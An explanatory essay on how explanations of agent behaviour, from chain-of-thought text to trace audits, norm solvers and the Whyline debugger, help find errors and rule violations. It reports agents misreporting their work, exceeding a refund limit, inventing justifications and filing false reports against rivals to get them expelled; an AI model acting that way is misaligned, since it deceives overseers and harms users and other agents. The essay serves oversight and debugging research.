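# Using explanations of agent behaviour to find errors and rule violations faster

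## What an agent's explanation is and how it can shorten the search for faults

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include a robot controller that plans a route through a warehouse and a language model with access to tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a payments system. Broadly, an explanation is any account, from any source, of why an agent acted as it did. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) defines explanation more narrowly as selecting and presenting the causes of a behaviour in answer to a why-question. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lists regulatory compliance, well-judged trust, teamwork between people and agents, and debugging among the uses of explanations. Debugging has the clearest test of the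 four, which is whether someone finds the fault sooner.

### Agents, runs and rules

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds. Under the policy, the agent needs a supervisor's approval to refund more than £200. A customer writes that two £120 lamps arrived broken and that someone in the shop has already agreed to a full refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds £240 without contacting a supervisor, and closes the ticket.

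A run is a single attempt by an agent at a task, here everything from the complaint to the closed ticket. The trace is the stored record of the run's observations, actions, tool results and any recorded reasons. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes a run as a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a its action and o what it observes in return. The paper defines success and failure over the whole sequence because a run can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable. A trace usually holds only part of that sequence. Actions and observations are easy to log, but most of a language model's internal state is not, and an explanation has to supply the missing part.

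A norm is a rule, standard or expectation about what an agent must, may or must not do. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, includes formal laws, military orders, informal customs and moral tenets. A violation is behaviour that departs from a norm, whether by mistake or on purpose. An error is a step that makes the agent fail at its task or do it badly, whether or not it breaks a norm. The £240 refund is a violation, but it may not be an error in handling the customer's complaint, because the lamps were broken and the customer got the money. A refund of £24 would have been an error but not a violation.

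In practice, too, errors and rule violations often occur separately. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes and wrote faulty code in 18%, and the two problems occurred in the same session at only 0.71 times the rate expected by chance. So one shouldn't expect a test suite that catches faulty code to catch rule violations too.

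### Detecting, locating and diagnosing

Chaduvula and colleagues write that practitioners want to know what failed, where, and why. Answering these questions involves three separate tasks. Detecting a fault means establishing that something in a run is wrong. Locating it means finding the step where the run went wrong and, where several agents work together, the agent responsible. Diagnosing it means finding out why it happened, well enough to know what to change.

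In the refund case, a one-line check on the actions in the trace (amount above £200, no approval beforehand) detects the violation, and the offending step is the refund call. The actions alone don't reveal the cause, because at least five causes fit them. The agent may have applied the limit to each lamp instead of the total. It may have taken the customer's remark about the shop as an approval. The limit may no longer have been in its working context, or the agent may have put an instruction to settle complaints quickly ahead of the limit. Or it may have registered the limit and exceeded it anyway. Each cause needs a different repair. A hard block in the payments tool would prevent the violation in all five cases, and a sensible retailer would install one, but the underlying fault would remain and could lead the agent to break other rules that nobody has hard-coded.

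Faults are seldom this easy to detect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-agent applications and injected ten types of fault into the surrounding machinery, including slow tools, corrupted tool outputs, misdirected requests and bypassed guardrails (automatic checks that should block forbidden requests). They then gave language models single traces with the labels removed. The best model named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. No model located the faulty component more than 31% of the time, and the best result for getting both type and location right was 22%. The bypassed guardrail, the fault closest to the refund case, remained almost entirely unsolved because the trace shows the check recording a pass, and only a reader who knows what the policy forbids can see that something is wrong. These faults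 came from outside the agents' own reasoning, so better reasons from the agents might not have exposed them.

Even when a fault is visible, its cause often cannot be identified. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the log in 27% of their episodes, and in closer to half of those involving faulty code. Poor records are part of the reason. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on 13,602 documented faults from 40 agent systems, distinguishes a fault from its visible symptom and its root cause. It concludes that weak error handling and thin logging make simple implementation mistakes hard to diagnose.

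### From debuggers to explainable agency

People wanted programs that could answer "why?" long before language-model agents existed. Expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could show the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Mycin, a medical system, is the famous example. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a documentation page for the agent-programming language GOAL, reports that people considered Mycin's explanations useful mainly to the developers debugging it.

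Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, linked debugging agent programs to explaining their behaviour. A programmer notices a defect when the program behaves unexpectedly, and has to explain that behaviour to locate the cause. Agent programs are suited to this approach because they choose actions from beliefs that a debugger can inspect. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions*, pointed out that they also need it more than most software, because they run several processes at once, in a changing environment, with complicated rules for recovering from failure. Winikoff set out to adapt the Whyline, a debugger that answers why and why-not questions and had already made a "dramatic difference" to programmers using the languages Alice and Java.

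The term "explainable agency" comes from Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They considered a robot that plans and carries out a mission with little or no contact along the way, and is then debriefed. They argued that such an agent needs four abilities. It should explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered. It should report what it did, in as much detail as the listener requires. It should explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. And it should do all this in terms that people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities. These abilities require an episodic memory, which stores the options, choices and reasons from the time of each decision. Langley and colleagues credited earlier military simulations by Johnson in 1994 and by van Lent and colleagues in 2004 with recording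 decisions and giving reasons on request, but knew of no system with all four abilities.

Their stated motive was trust more than fault-finding. Soon after, *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of work by using methods for debugging agent programs to answer questions from people who use robots.

### Four sources of explanation

An explanation of the £240 refund could come from four places, and how much it can show depends on how it came into being.

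A readout comes directly from an agent's recorded goals and rules. It is available for agents that store these explicitly, most commonly belief-desire-intention agents, whose programs record their beliefs, their goals and the actions they have committed to. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which a log keeps every past mental state and action, and an algorithm picks out the beliefs and goals that led to a given action on request. For a refund agent, the readout might be the stored belief that the limit applies per item. Because the program acts on the same structures that the log copies, the readout shows the real grounds of the decision. Langley argues that only this kind of insight should count as an explanation, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. A readout can still leave open how a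 false belief got in. A language-model agent has no table of beliefs to consult. A developer can read out its instructions and settings, but this shows only what rule the agent received, not what it did with the rule.

Language models instead offer a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, before it answers or acts. In the refund run, the model might write that each lamp costs £120, both are under the limit, and no approval is necessary. That would immediately point to one of the five causes, and it would exist before any money moved. Chaduvula and colleagues nevertheless call such text "necessary but insufficient". It is the agent's own report and can differ from what drives the behaviour, especially where tool results or stored memories dominate the next step. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the action, tool output and change of state that followed.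 Omissions are also hard to interpret, since a chain of thought that never mentions approval could come from an agent that forgot the limit or from one that disregarded it.

An explanation given afterwards can answer a supervisor's specific questions, such as why the agent sent no approval request, or what it would have done had the lamps cost £250 each. An agent with an episodic memory can look the answer up. A language model composes a new answer from whatever part of the transcript it still has, and Sado and colleagues note that an after-the-fact explanation need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. The reply about the price per lamp might be true, or it might only be the account that best fits the transcript. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, coding agents misreported their own work, typically by claiming success or completion too early. A developer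 can check what an agent did, but the agent's statements about why it did it are harder to check, and I see no reason to expect them to be more accurate.

Another system can write an account from the trace without the agent's cooperation. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break a task into requirements and ask three yes-or-no questions about each at every step: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether anything returned by the environment supports it. In the refund example, the agent acts as if the requirement "a supervisor has approved" is settled, but neither its text nor the environment supports that, so the scheme labels the requirement "ungrounded". The label identifies precisely what support is missing, but not why. Vineis and colleagues make clear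 that the method also does not judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

The quality of these outside accounts depends heavily on how a system produces them. The step-by-step method recovered between 64% and 90% of what human annotators had recorded by hand from 32 traces, depending on the agent. When Vineis and colleagues just prompted a language model to fill in the same report for one of those agents, it recovered under 8%, on a strict scoring that counted any discrepancy as a miss.

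Other outside methods judge a trace against a list of possible failings. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to check the full transcripts of more than 2,000 simulated agents for norm violations. Chaduvula and colleagues applied the same approach to an airline customer-service agent. Their judge found that the agent lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. But it also flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a flag can mark a harmless slip rather than the cause of a failure.

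Finding evidence about causes requires changing something and watching the result. In the system that Gyevnár and colleagues built, a language model queries a driving simulator about what would happen if, for example, one car were absent or turned at a different moment, and writes its explanation from the results. The retailer could likewise rerun the refund conversation without the customer's remark about the shop. If the agent still gives the refund in repeated runs, the remark was probably not needed to produce it. This works only if the developer can recreate the situation and the agent behaves there as it does in service.

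### How reasons save time, and what has to be true

An agent's stated reason saves time earliest when it shows what the agent intends before the effect appears. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes agents that check their goals, plans and actions against norms in turn. A coding agent whose goal involves storing user inputs against a privacy rule would drop or revise the goal before writing any code. A monitor (a person or program that reads traces and flags likely violations or errors) could spot the refund agent's line about the price per lamp and hold the payment. This works only if the intention appears in the text before the action and the monitor reads it in time, so an account given afterwards cannot help in this way.

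Reasons can also cut the number of causes to check. Suppose the five possible causes of the refund are equally likely and the developer tests them one by one. In random order, that takes three tests on average. If an explanation names the correct cause with probability p and the developer tests the named cause first, the average becomes 3.5 − 2.5p. That is one and a half tests if the explanation is right 80% of the time, and three if it is right 20% of the time, which is no better than picking a cause at random. Below 20%, the explanation makes the search longer, even before counting the time spent reading it. The saving therefore depends on faithfulness, which is how far a stated reason matches what produced the behaviour. It also depends on the developer testing the named cause, because a developer who trusts a wrong explanation will repair the wrong thing and the violation will recur.

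The last use of an explanation is to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate decision to break a rule. Langley gives the example of a driver who speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driving looks reckless unless we know that the driver understood the traffic laws and put the friend's life ahead of them. Reviewers can rarely make this distinction from an agent's log. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of constraint violations to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received, but this is a residual category that leaves open whether the agent misapplied the rule or chose to ignore it.

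What the retailer should do next depends on why the agent exceeded the limit. If the agent misread it as a limit per item, rewriting one sentence of the policy may be enough. If the agent understood the limit and exceeded it anyway, the retailer has to find out which other rules it treats the same way, and should probably stop it from handling refunds in the meantime. To rely on the agent's stated reason, the retailer must assume that the agent wouldn't present a deliberate breach as a misunderstanding, and that assumption is weakest when the breach was deliberate.

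## State the rules and judge a departure by the reasons given for it

A rule can be used to show that an agent's reason is bad only if the rule is complete enough to contradict that reason. The refund policy requires the agent to get a supervisor's approval to refund more than £200, but it doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole complaint, or what counts as approval. An agent that applied the limit to each lamp went against what the retailer meant, but arguably not against the policy's wording.

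### Writing a rule that can contradict a reason

Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, separate regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit something, from constitutive norms, which settle what counts as what. The refund policy needs both. A fuller version, still invented, might look like this:

| Part of the rule | In plain language | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The amount is everything the agent pays out on one complaint. | total(R) = sum of payments on R |
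| Definition | Only an entry that a supervisor makes on the ticket before the payment counts as approval. | approved(R) if supervisor_entry(R) |
| Prohibition with a condition | The agent must not refund more than £200 without approval. | d1: normally ¬permitted(pay(R)) if total(R) > 200, ¬approved(R) |
| Permission that creates an exception | The agent may refund any amount on a product that its maker has recalled. | d2: normally permitted(pay(R)) if recalled(R) |
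| Priority | The recall permission overrides the limit. | prefer(d2, d1) |
| Obligation after a breach | If the agent has exceeded the limit with neither an approval nor a recall, it must tell a supervisor. | obl(notify(R)) if paid(R), total(R) > 200, ¬approved(R), ¬recalled(R) |

Here R is a complaint, ¬ means "not", and "normally" marks a rule that allows exceptions. The notation simplifies AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), which Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use to write the rules of a nurse-scheduling agent in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. Other logicians write O(p), F(p) and P(p) for "p is obligatory", "p is forbidden" and "p is permitted".

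*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines when a norm is active, defeated or violated. A norm is active if its condition follows from the known facts. Another norm defeats it if that norm permits the opposite and its own condition also follows from those facts. An agent violates an active, undefeated obligation if the known facts do not establish that it took the required action, and violates an active, undefeated prohibition if they establish that it took the forbidden one. Gaps in the log can therefore make a required notification that was sent look like a violation, or a forbidden payment look like compliance.

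Most reasons that the refund agent could give are objections to one part of the rule. If the agent says "Each lamp is under the limit", it is disputing the amount, and the definition shows that it is wrong. If it says "The shop has already agreed", it is disputing the lack of approval, and the ticket shows whether the shop did agree. An agent that puts quick settlement ahead of the limit is relying on a priority that nobody wrote. If the limit was no longer in the agent's working context, the developer needs to check which instructions the agent had at that step, because the rule may be sound but may not have reached the agent. If the agent acknowledges the limit and exceeds it anyway, it isn't disputing any part of the rule, and the only remaining question is whether it had good enough grounds.

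### Deriving the block and the explanation from the same rules

Once the rules are in this form, a solver (a program that works out what follows from rules and facts) can restrict an agent and explain the restriction. Neufeld and van Berkel start from a normative supervisor, a separate module attached to a reinforcement-learning agent. Such an agent learns from rewards and tends to break norms when doing so increases its reward.

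At each step, the agent sends the module its current state and the actions open to it. For each action, the module lists the facts that would hold if the agent took it. It adds background knowledge, such as which square lies north of which, and the norms, and hands everything to the solver. The solver returns Ans(a), the set of facts, obligations and prohibitions that hold if the agent takes action a. The module then counts violations:

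Viol(a) = (number of p with O(p) in Ans(a) and p not in Ans(a)) + (number of p with both F(p) and p in Ans(a))

The module gives the agent only the actions that break the fewest norms, so the agent always has a move, even when every action breaks at least one. For the refund agent, paying £240 at once would break at least one norm and asking a supervisor would break none, so the module would not offer immediate payment as an option. The module can also run during training, when it leaves every action open and adds a punishment whenever the agent picks one the module would have blocked.

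The count treats all violations alike. The module compares the values behind the broken norms only when several actions tie and each still breaks a norm. It then prefers the action that spares the more important value. It would therefore choose an action that breaks one safety norm over an action that breaks two trivial ones, because the two would not tie. Merhout and Inclezan instead assign a penalty to each rule. Their scheduler adds 5 points for understaffing a shift, plus one for each missing nurse, but only 3 for splitting a nurse's days off. Someone has to choose those numbers, but a reviewer can at least see and dispute them.

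The narrator consists of this supervisor and an explainer. In Neufeld and van Berkel's example, a passenger asks a taxi to drive east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi drives west, and the passenger demands to know why. The first part of the explanation lists, for each possible action, the facts, the norms in force and the number of violations, which is three for driving west. The second part traces how the norms came into force. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and in an emergency the taxi must be at a safe place. It isn't at one, so it must head towards one, which it does by driving west. The trace also shows that driving west does not fulfil the taxi's duty to the passenger. Driving east has the same number of violations, so the explanation ends by comparing values. Driving east opposes Safety and driving west opposes Duty, and Safety ranks higher.

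The same drive west could have had a different explanation. The full rule set contains a permission not to be at the destination in an emergency, which Neufeld and van Berkel left out here to produce a conflict. The permission would have made an exception to the duty to be at the hotel, so the taxi would not have violated anything by being elsewhere. Without it, the taxi violates that duty to fulfil a more important one. A developer who counts violations will therefore get different totals for identical behaviour, depending on how the rule is written.

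The explanation comes from the computation that removed the other actions, so it gives the real grounds for removing them, unless whoever wrote a norm attached a misleading sentence for the explainer to print. But it covers only the filter. When several actions pass, the agent chooses by its learned estimate of reward, which the explainer can't access. The module also looks at most one step ahead. An agent can learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later, and Neufeld and van Berkel leave explaining such cases to future work. They demonstrate the explainer only on this game and don't test whether it helps anyone find a fault.

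*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) compares whole courses of action instead of single steps. Its rules are written in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". With G for "always", the refund limit without its recall exception would be G ¬(pay(R) ∧ total(R) > 200 ∧ ¬approved(R)). Each rule has a priority and a weight. Rules of equal priority are traded off by weight, but following a lower-priority rule never makes up for breaking a higher-priority one.

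Their test case is a robot sent to buy a pair of glasses and a watch with enough money for only one of them. A rule against leaving with unpaid goods outranks the rule to bring back everything. The robot buys the glasses. Asked why it didn't leave with both items, it works out a way it could have (pick up both, pay for the watch, leave), finds that this would have broken the more important rule, and gives that as its reason. Asked why it bought the glasses, it finds that buying the watch would have been equally good and says so. It also corrects questions that rest on a false premise and recognises when no alternative was possible.

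This approach has a serious gap for finding faults, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has an accurate model of its world and has acted optimally under its rules. Its answers therefore never allow for the possibility that the alternative might have been better, which is the case a developer is looking for. A developer could drop the assumption and run the same comparison on a stored trace, where an alternative with a lower violation cost would show that the agent erred and what it could have done instead. In their evaluation, people found the robot's answers more intelligible than those of simpler variants and put more trust in its ability to obey norms, but the added trust is of doubtful benefit because the answers presuppose that the robot was right.

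### Deciding whether a reason justifies the violation

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that even when a monitor is certain an agent broke a norm, that isn't enough to decide what to do about it, because agents can, and sometimes should, break norms on purpose. A robot guide dog told to go forward should disobey if a car is running the red light. Nobody can write rules for every such case outside a small, controlled environment. As with Langley's speeding driver, the action alone doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds, so someone has to ask for its reasons.

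Slavkovik and colleagues sort the answers into explanations, which make clear how the violation came about; justifications, which give grounds for not punishing it; and excuses, which show that complying was out of the agent's control. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, make a similar distinction using the example of a missed delivery. "My supplier was late" explains the missed delivery but doesn't justify it, while "an emergency forces me not to deliver" can justify it, because the norms themselves attach consequences to the concept of an emergency.

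The scheme has three stages. The first is to work out which norms applied and which the agent broke, request missing information such as the agent's reason, and check whether a justification warrants a waiver. The second is to assign each remaining violation to exactly one type, and the third is to apply the response for that type.

| Type | Example | What identifies it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
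| Unintentional violation | An agent did not know that a norm applied | An excuse that holds up | Milder response, clearer rules |
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to save time | No other type fits | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds with a passenger in a medical emergency | A justification that holds up and that the enforcement policy accepts | Record the violation, waive or reduce the sanction |
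| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images to promote breast-cancer checks | Open protest by someone who accepts the sanction | Sanction, and a record for those who review the rules |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show off its owner's wealth | Open violation, no reason, and a wish for the sanction | Sanction, and no influence on the review |

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy, so a waiver changes the sanction but leaves the violation on record. A developer searching for faults can later retrieve every waived case and look for a pattern.

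The scheme's weak point is its check on justifications. At a minimum, a justification has to be relevant to the violation, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. Suppose the refund agent writes that the customer was in financial hardship and couldn't wait for a supervisor. The claim is relevant and fits the agent's own account, and the retailer keeps no records of its customers' finances that could contradict it, so it passes even if it is false. Invented justifications are therefore most likely to pass where the records are thinnest, and a language model can easily write one for any act. The scheme can also be too harsh. It treats a violation as direct disobedience by default, so an agent that made an honest mistake and explains it badly is classed with deliberate offenders. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the scheme in a running system, and they assume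 that whoever applies it never errs.

There is evidence that agents will exploit a process that relies on their word. In simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents competed for rewards and could report each other for violating norms. Some ran on models that had been further trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to reporting. These agents filed false reports against competitors, and in some runs they stated in their reasoning that they wanted to remove a rival. When any report was enough to expel an agent, the process removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in two of the three environments. The reports were accusations rather than justifications, but an agent stands to gain from being believed in both cases.

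Two defences follow. The enforcement policy can list the grounds for a waiver in advance and demand positive evidence for them from a source that the agent cannot write to, such as the maker's recall notice. It can also give less weight to agents whose earlier claims proved false. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* does this for reports with a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

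where v is the number of an agent's reports that a check confirmed, f the number that it rejected, and k the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second to 1/6, and each further one costs more than the last, so an agent can't buy back its credit by mixing in true reports. Of the five mechanisms in the study, this one came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. A retailer could keep the same score for justifications, provided that someone checks enough of them to know which were false.

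### Rules in ordinary language

Few retailers will write their policies in formal logic. A language-model agent usually gets its rules as prose in a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions but leaves out some of what the business expects. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that added a bag to Bob's reservation at Alice's request and charged Bob's credit card. The prompt told the agent to identify the user, and the tool accepted any reservation number, but neither required the user to own the reservation.

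Their tool, AgenTest, uses a language model to extract rules from the system prompt and tool definitions, and to infer others from general knowledge of the business. It then splits each rule into Given–When–Then cases. One case for the lamps might be "Given two broken £120 lamps and no approval on the ticket, when the customer asks for a full refund, then the agent must not pay." Splitting matters most for rules with several alternatives. The airline allows cancellation on any of four grounds, so a test of whether the agent wrongly cancels must use a booking that meets none of them. A booking that fails on one ground may still qualify on another. AgenTest also distinguishes "may" from "must", so an agent passes if it declines to do something that was allowed but not required.

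For airline, retail and telecom agents, this produced 551 cases, and human annotators judged 88% of them correct. The figure was 100% for rules from the tool definitions and 81% for rules the model had inferred from general knowledge. Some of the incorrect ones had no support in the source, some contradicted it and some left out a condition. So when an agent appears to violate an inferred rule, someone who can speak for the business needs to confirm the violation before anyone blames the agent.

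AgenTest then sets up each situation, has a simulated customer talk to the agent, and checks the messages, tool calls and changes to the data against criteria it fixed beforehand. After manual review, Quan and colleagues counted 89 cases with violations when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when it ran on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Only 6 of the 89 appeared with straightforward customers. The others appeared when the customer did something awkward, such as mentioning an over-limit item only when asked or stating a false premise. The lamp customer may have done the latter by claiming that the shop had agreed. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state of the data showed no sign of it.

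Two annotators assigned a root cause to each case with a violation by checking whether the prompt or tools stated the rule and, if so, whether the agent tried to follow it. With DeepSeek, the rule was implicit in 51% of these cases, stated but ignored in 30%, and stated but misapplied in 19%. With Qwen, the shares were 36%, 26% and 37%. Developers should state an implicit rule or build it into the tools, enforce an ignored rule in the tools, and reword a misapplied one. Both models had the same prompts and tools, so a developer who changes the model has to diagnose the agent again.

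These labels narrow the search but don't finish it. "Ignored" leaves open whether the agent broke the rule knowingly, as did the residual category of Tang and colleagues. Whether a rule counts as "implicit" or "misapplied" also depends on how the policy is worded. An agent that takes the customer's remark as an approval breaks an implicit rule under the retailer's original policy, because nobody had defined approval. Under the fuller version, the same act counts as misapplying a rule.

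Language models can also judge complete runs against norms written in prose, although early results were poor. In a 2024 pilot by He, Ranathunga and colleagues, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, ChatGPT-4 was right in 86% of its judgements on 80 short household stories but missed about half of the actual violations. The more recent *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* used a small model as a classifier. It scored an agent's last three rounds of actions as 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 counted as a violation. A stronger model checked the classifier by applying detailed written criteria to the full transcripts of 2,263 agents, using Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment. The stronger model confirmed 88% to 97% of the classifier's flags, but the classifier caught only 76%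 to 80% of the violators that the stronger model found, so the study's violation rates are probably too low. Because both judges were language models, this check would not reveal a mistake that they shared.

A developer also wouldn't get such precise flags in ordinary use. In the chatbot environment, the classifier flagged 60 of the 339 agents that the fuller review had cleared, a false-positive rate of 18%. Its flags were still 88% correct because about 62% of the agents were violators. If only 5% of agents broke a norm, the same recall and false-positive rate would make roughly one flag in five correct. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on agents that had broken no norm, and a quick way to check each agent's reasons would help more than a slightly better detector.

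### When the fault is in the rule

A violation can also be evidence that the norm is faulty. *Graph-based Norm Explanation* proposes using graphs to show system designers why a norm became active or why an agent violated it, so that they can avoid incorrect norms, remove redundant ones and reduce conflicts. Each of these faults shows up differently in the explanations.

Conflict is the easiest to recognise, because every available action breaks a rule. Suppose the retailer also requires the agent to settle each complaint within one conversation, and no supervisor works at night. At 2 a.m., paying the £240 breaks the limit and waiting breaks the deadline. Retraining the agent would not help. The retailer has to rank the two rules or add an exception, such as letting the agent promise an answer in the morning. The shopping robot of Kasenberg and colleagues gives the clearest signal of conflict.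 It acts optimally by assumption, so it lists a broken rule only when it could not have satisfied all its rules together. Designers can also check for conflicts before an incident. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) sets out formal procedures that determine which obligations bind an agent in a given situation, whether a choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all together.

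A norm is incorrect when the explanation applies it accurately and the result is still one that nobody wants. For example, the hurricane taxi's norms oblige it to be at the destination as soon as it has a passenger, which is impossible at the moment of pick-up, so every normal journey begins with a violation. Neufeld and van Berkel therefore add a second duty, to head towards the destination while the first is unfulfilled, and they use a similar pair of duties for reaching safety. With the narrator switched on, violations of the duty to head for safety fell from about 7 per episode to none, while violations of the duty to be at a safe place fell only from 10 to 8, since a taxi needs time to get there. Counting those 8 as the agent's errors would penalise it for unavoidable travel time. The taxi also delivered 55% of its passengers, down from 98%, partly because it ran out of time while waiting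 at safe points. The explanations for those waits would cite the safety norm correctly, so whoever wrote the norm has to decide whether the waits are worth the lost fares.

Redundant norms are harder to find because they cause no violations of their own. With a solver, a developer can delete one norm, recompute the allowed actions for a set of recorded situations, and check whether any change. If none do, the norm made no difference in those situations, though it may be meant for a rare one missing from the set. Duplicates are common in rules written in prose. Quan and colleagues removed 120 of the 483 rules that AgenTest had first collected because they overlapped with others. Duplicates become dangerous when someone later raises the refund limit in the system prompt but forgets to update the old figure in the payments tool's description.

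Missing norms are harder still, because an agent can't cite a rule that doesn't exist when it explains what it did. The sign of a missing norm is that an agent follows all its instructions and explains its action coherently, but the action is still unacceptable. Of the 19 cases in which AgenTest caught agents acting on another customer's data, 17 came from implicit rules. Quan and colleagues treat these as defects of the whole agent, to be fixed in the prompt or the tools and not necessarily in the model. An ownership check in the reservation tool would have protected Bob regardless of how the agent reasoned.

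Waivers can show in the same way that a policy is missing an exception. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a justified exception leaves the norms unchanged, which makes sense for a single emergency. But if the retailer waives the limit every week because products are under recall, the policy should include an exception for recalls, as in the table above. The agent then doesn't have to break a rule and justify it afterwards, and a reviewer can check a recall notice instead of judging an argument.

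## Ask the agent why it acted, and why it did not act otherwise

Once a reviewer knows which rule an agent may have broken, the obvious next step is to ask the agent why. A program can look up the answer in a record of the run, and the clearest evidence that this saves time comes from ordinary software.

### Working back from output to cause

Most debugging tools require a developer to pick a line of code or a variable to inspect, which means guessing the cause first. Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* that these first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time in their studies of developers. With their alternative, the Whyline, the developer clicks on something in the program's on-screen output and chooses a "why did" or "why didn't" question about it from a menu.

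To answer a question, the Whyline needs a recording of the run. As Java loads each part of the program, the tool inserts instructions that log two kinds of event. Control events, which include method calls, branches and exceptions, show which code ran. Data events, which are mostly assignments, show where values came from. To limit the slowdown, the tool doesn't log what it can work out later. For the statement x = a + b + c, it logs the sum and the assignment but not a and b, because it already has their values from earlier assignments.

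One of the test programs was a small painting application whose colour sliders produced the wrong colours. With the Whyline, a developer draws a stroke, closes the program, loads the recording and asks why the stroke is black. The tool traces the stroke back to the event that supplied its colour. From any event, the developer can ask where a value came from, or which call or branch caused that code to run. One follow-up question leads to the line that creates the colour, where the programmer had used the green slider for the blue component. Developers with the Whyline found this error in half the time taken by developers with ordinary tools, who needed a median of 10 minutes and mostly searched for "color", which had 62 matches across nine files.

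"Why didn't" questions have no event to start from, so the tool finds the code that would have produced the missing output and looks for whatever stopped it from running. Ko and Myers distinguish three possible answers in *Designing the Whyline*. The event may have happened without the developer noticing. It may have been impossible, for instance because nothing in the program calls the code that produces it. Or a particular chain of events may have prevented it.

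In one of their sessions, a programmer was building a Pac-Man game and expected Pac-Man to shrink when the ghost touched him. When he didn't, she asked why. The answer showed that he had already eaten the big dot, which prevents the shrinking. The program was working correctly, and she had either missed the dot or forgotten the rule. "Let's try again without getting the big dot," she said. She could check the explanation by rerunning the game with that one condition changed.

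### What the Whyline experiments found

That session was part of the first evaluation, in 2004, which used Alice, a simple language for building animated 3D worlds. Participants had 90 minutes to create a Pac-Man game with six specified behaviours. Five had the Whyline, and four in an earlier study worked without it. Six debugging problems arose identically in both studies, and Ko and Myers compared the time from noticing each failure to diagnosing it. The Whyline cut this time from 330 seconds to 38 for one problem, and from 49 to 10 for another. On average, it cut the time by a factor of 7.8. Its users also completed about 40% more of the game.

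The factor of eight is a weak estimate because it comes from only nine people. The comparison covers only problems that happened to match, and the researchers changed the tool between sessions. The first participant found it useful for none of his three questions, partly because the prototype didn't yet support "why didn't" questions, while the last participant found it useful for all five. But the gap is wide on all six problems, so it is unlikely to come from a single lucky case.

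The Java study was a better test. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program of 150,000 lines that none of them knew. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with a breakpoint debugger, which pauses the program at chosen lines. Each participant had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and recommend a change.

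| Task | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded with breakpoints | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that did nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | About twice as fast with the Whyline |
| Repair a list that left out classes with identical names | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No difference, because most people ran out of time |

The usual summary, that Whyline users succeeded three times as often and twice as fast, therefore describes the easier task. The Whyline also helped on the harder task, but most of its users still failed. The samples were small, and neither group could edit the program, which developers normally do when testing an idea. The results also may not apply to developers who know their code well.

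Designers of such a tool for agents can learn from how people failed. Whyline users generally recognised the faulty method (a named block of code) when they reached it, while people in the other group often read it, decided it was unimportant and never returned. On the harder task, even those who found the right method were slow to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the fact that the tool lacked information about what the program was supposed to do. It could show why an entry was not in the list, but not that the entry should have been there.

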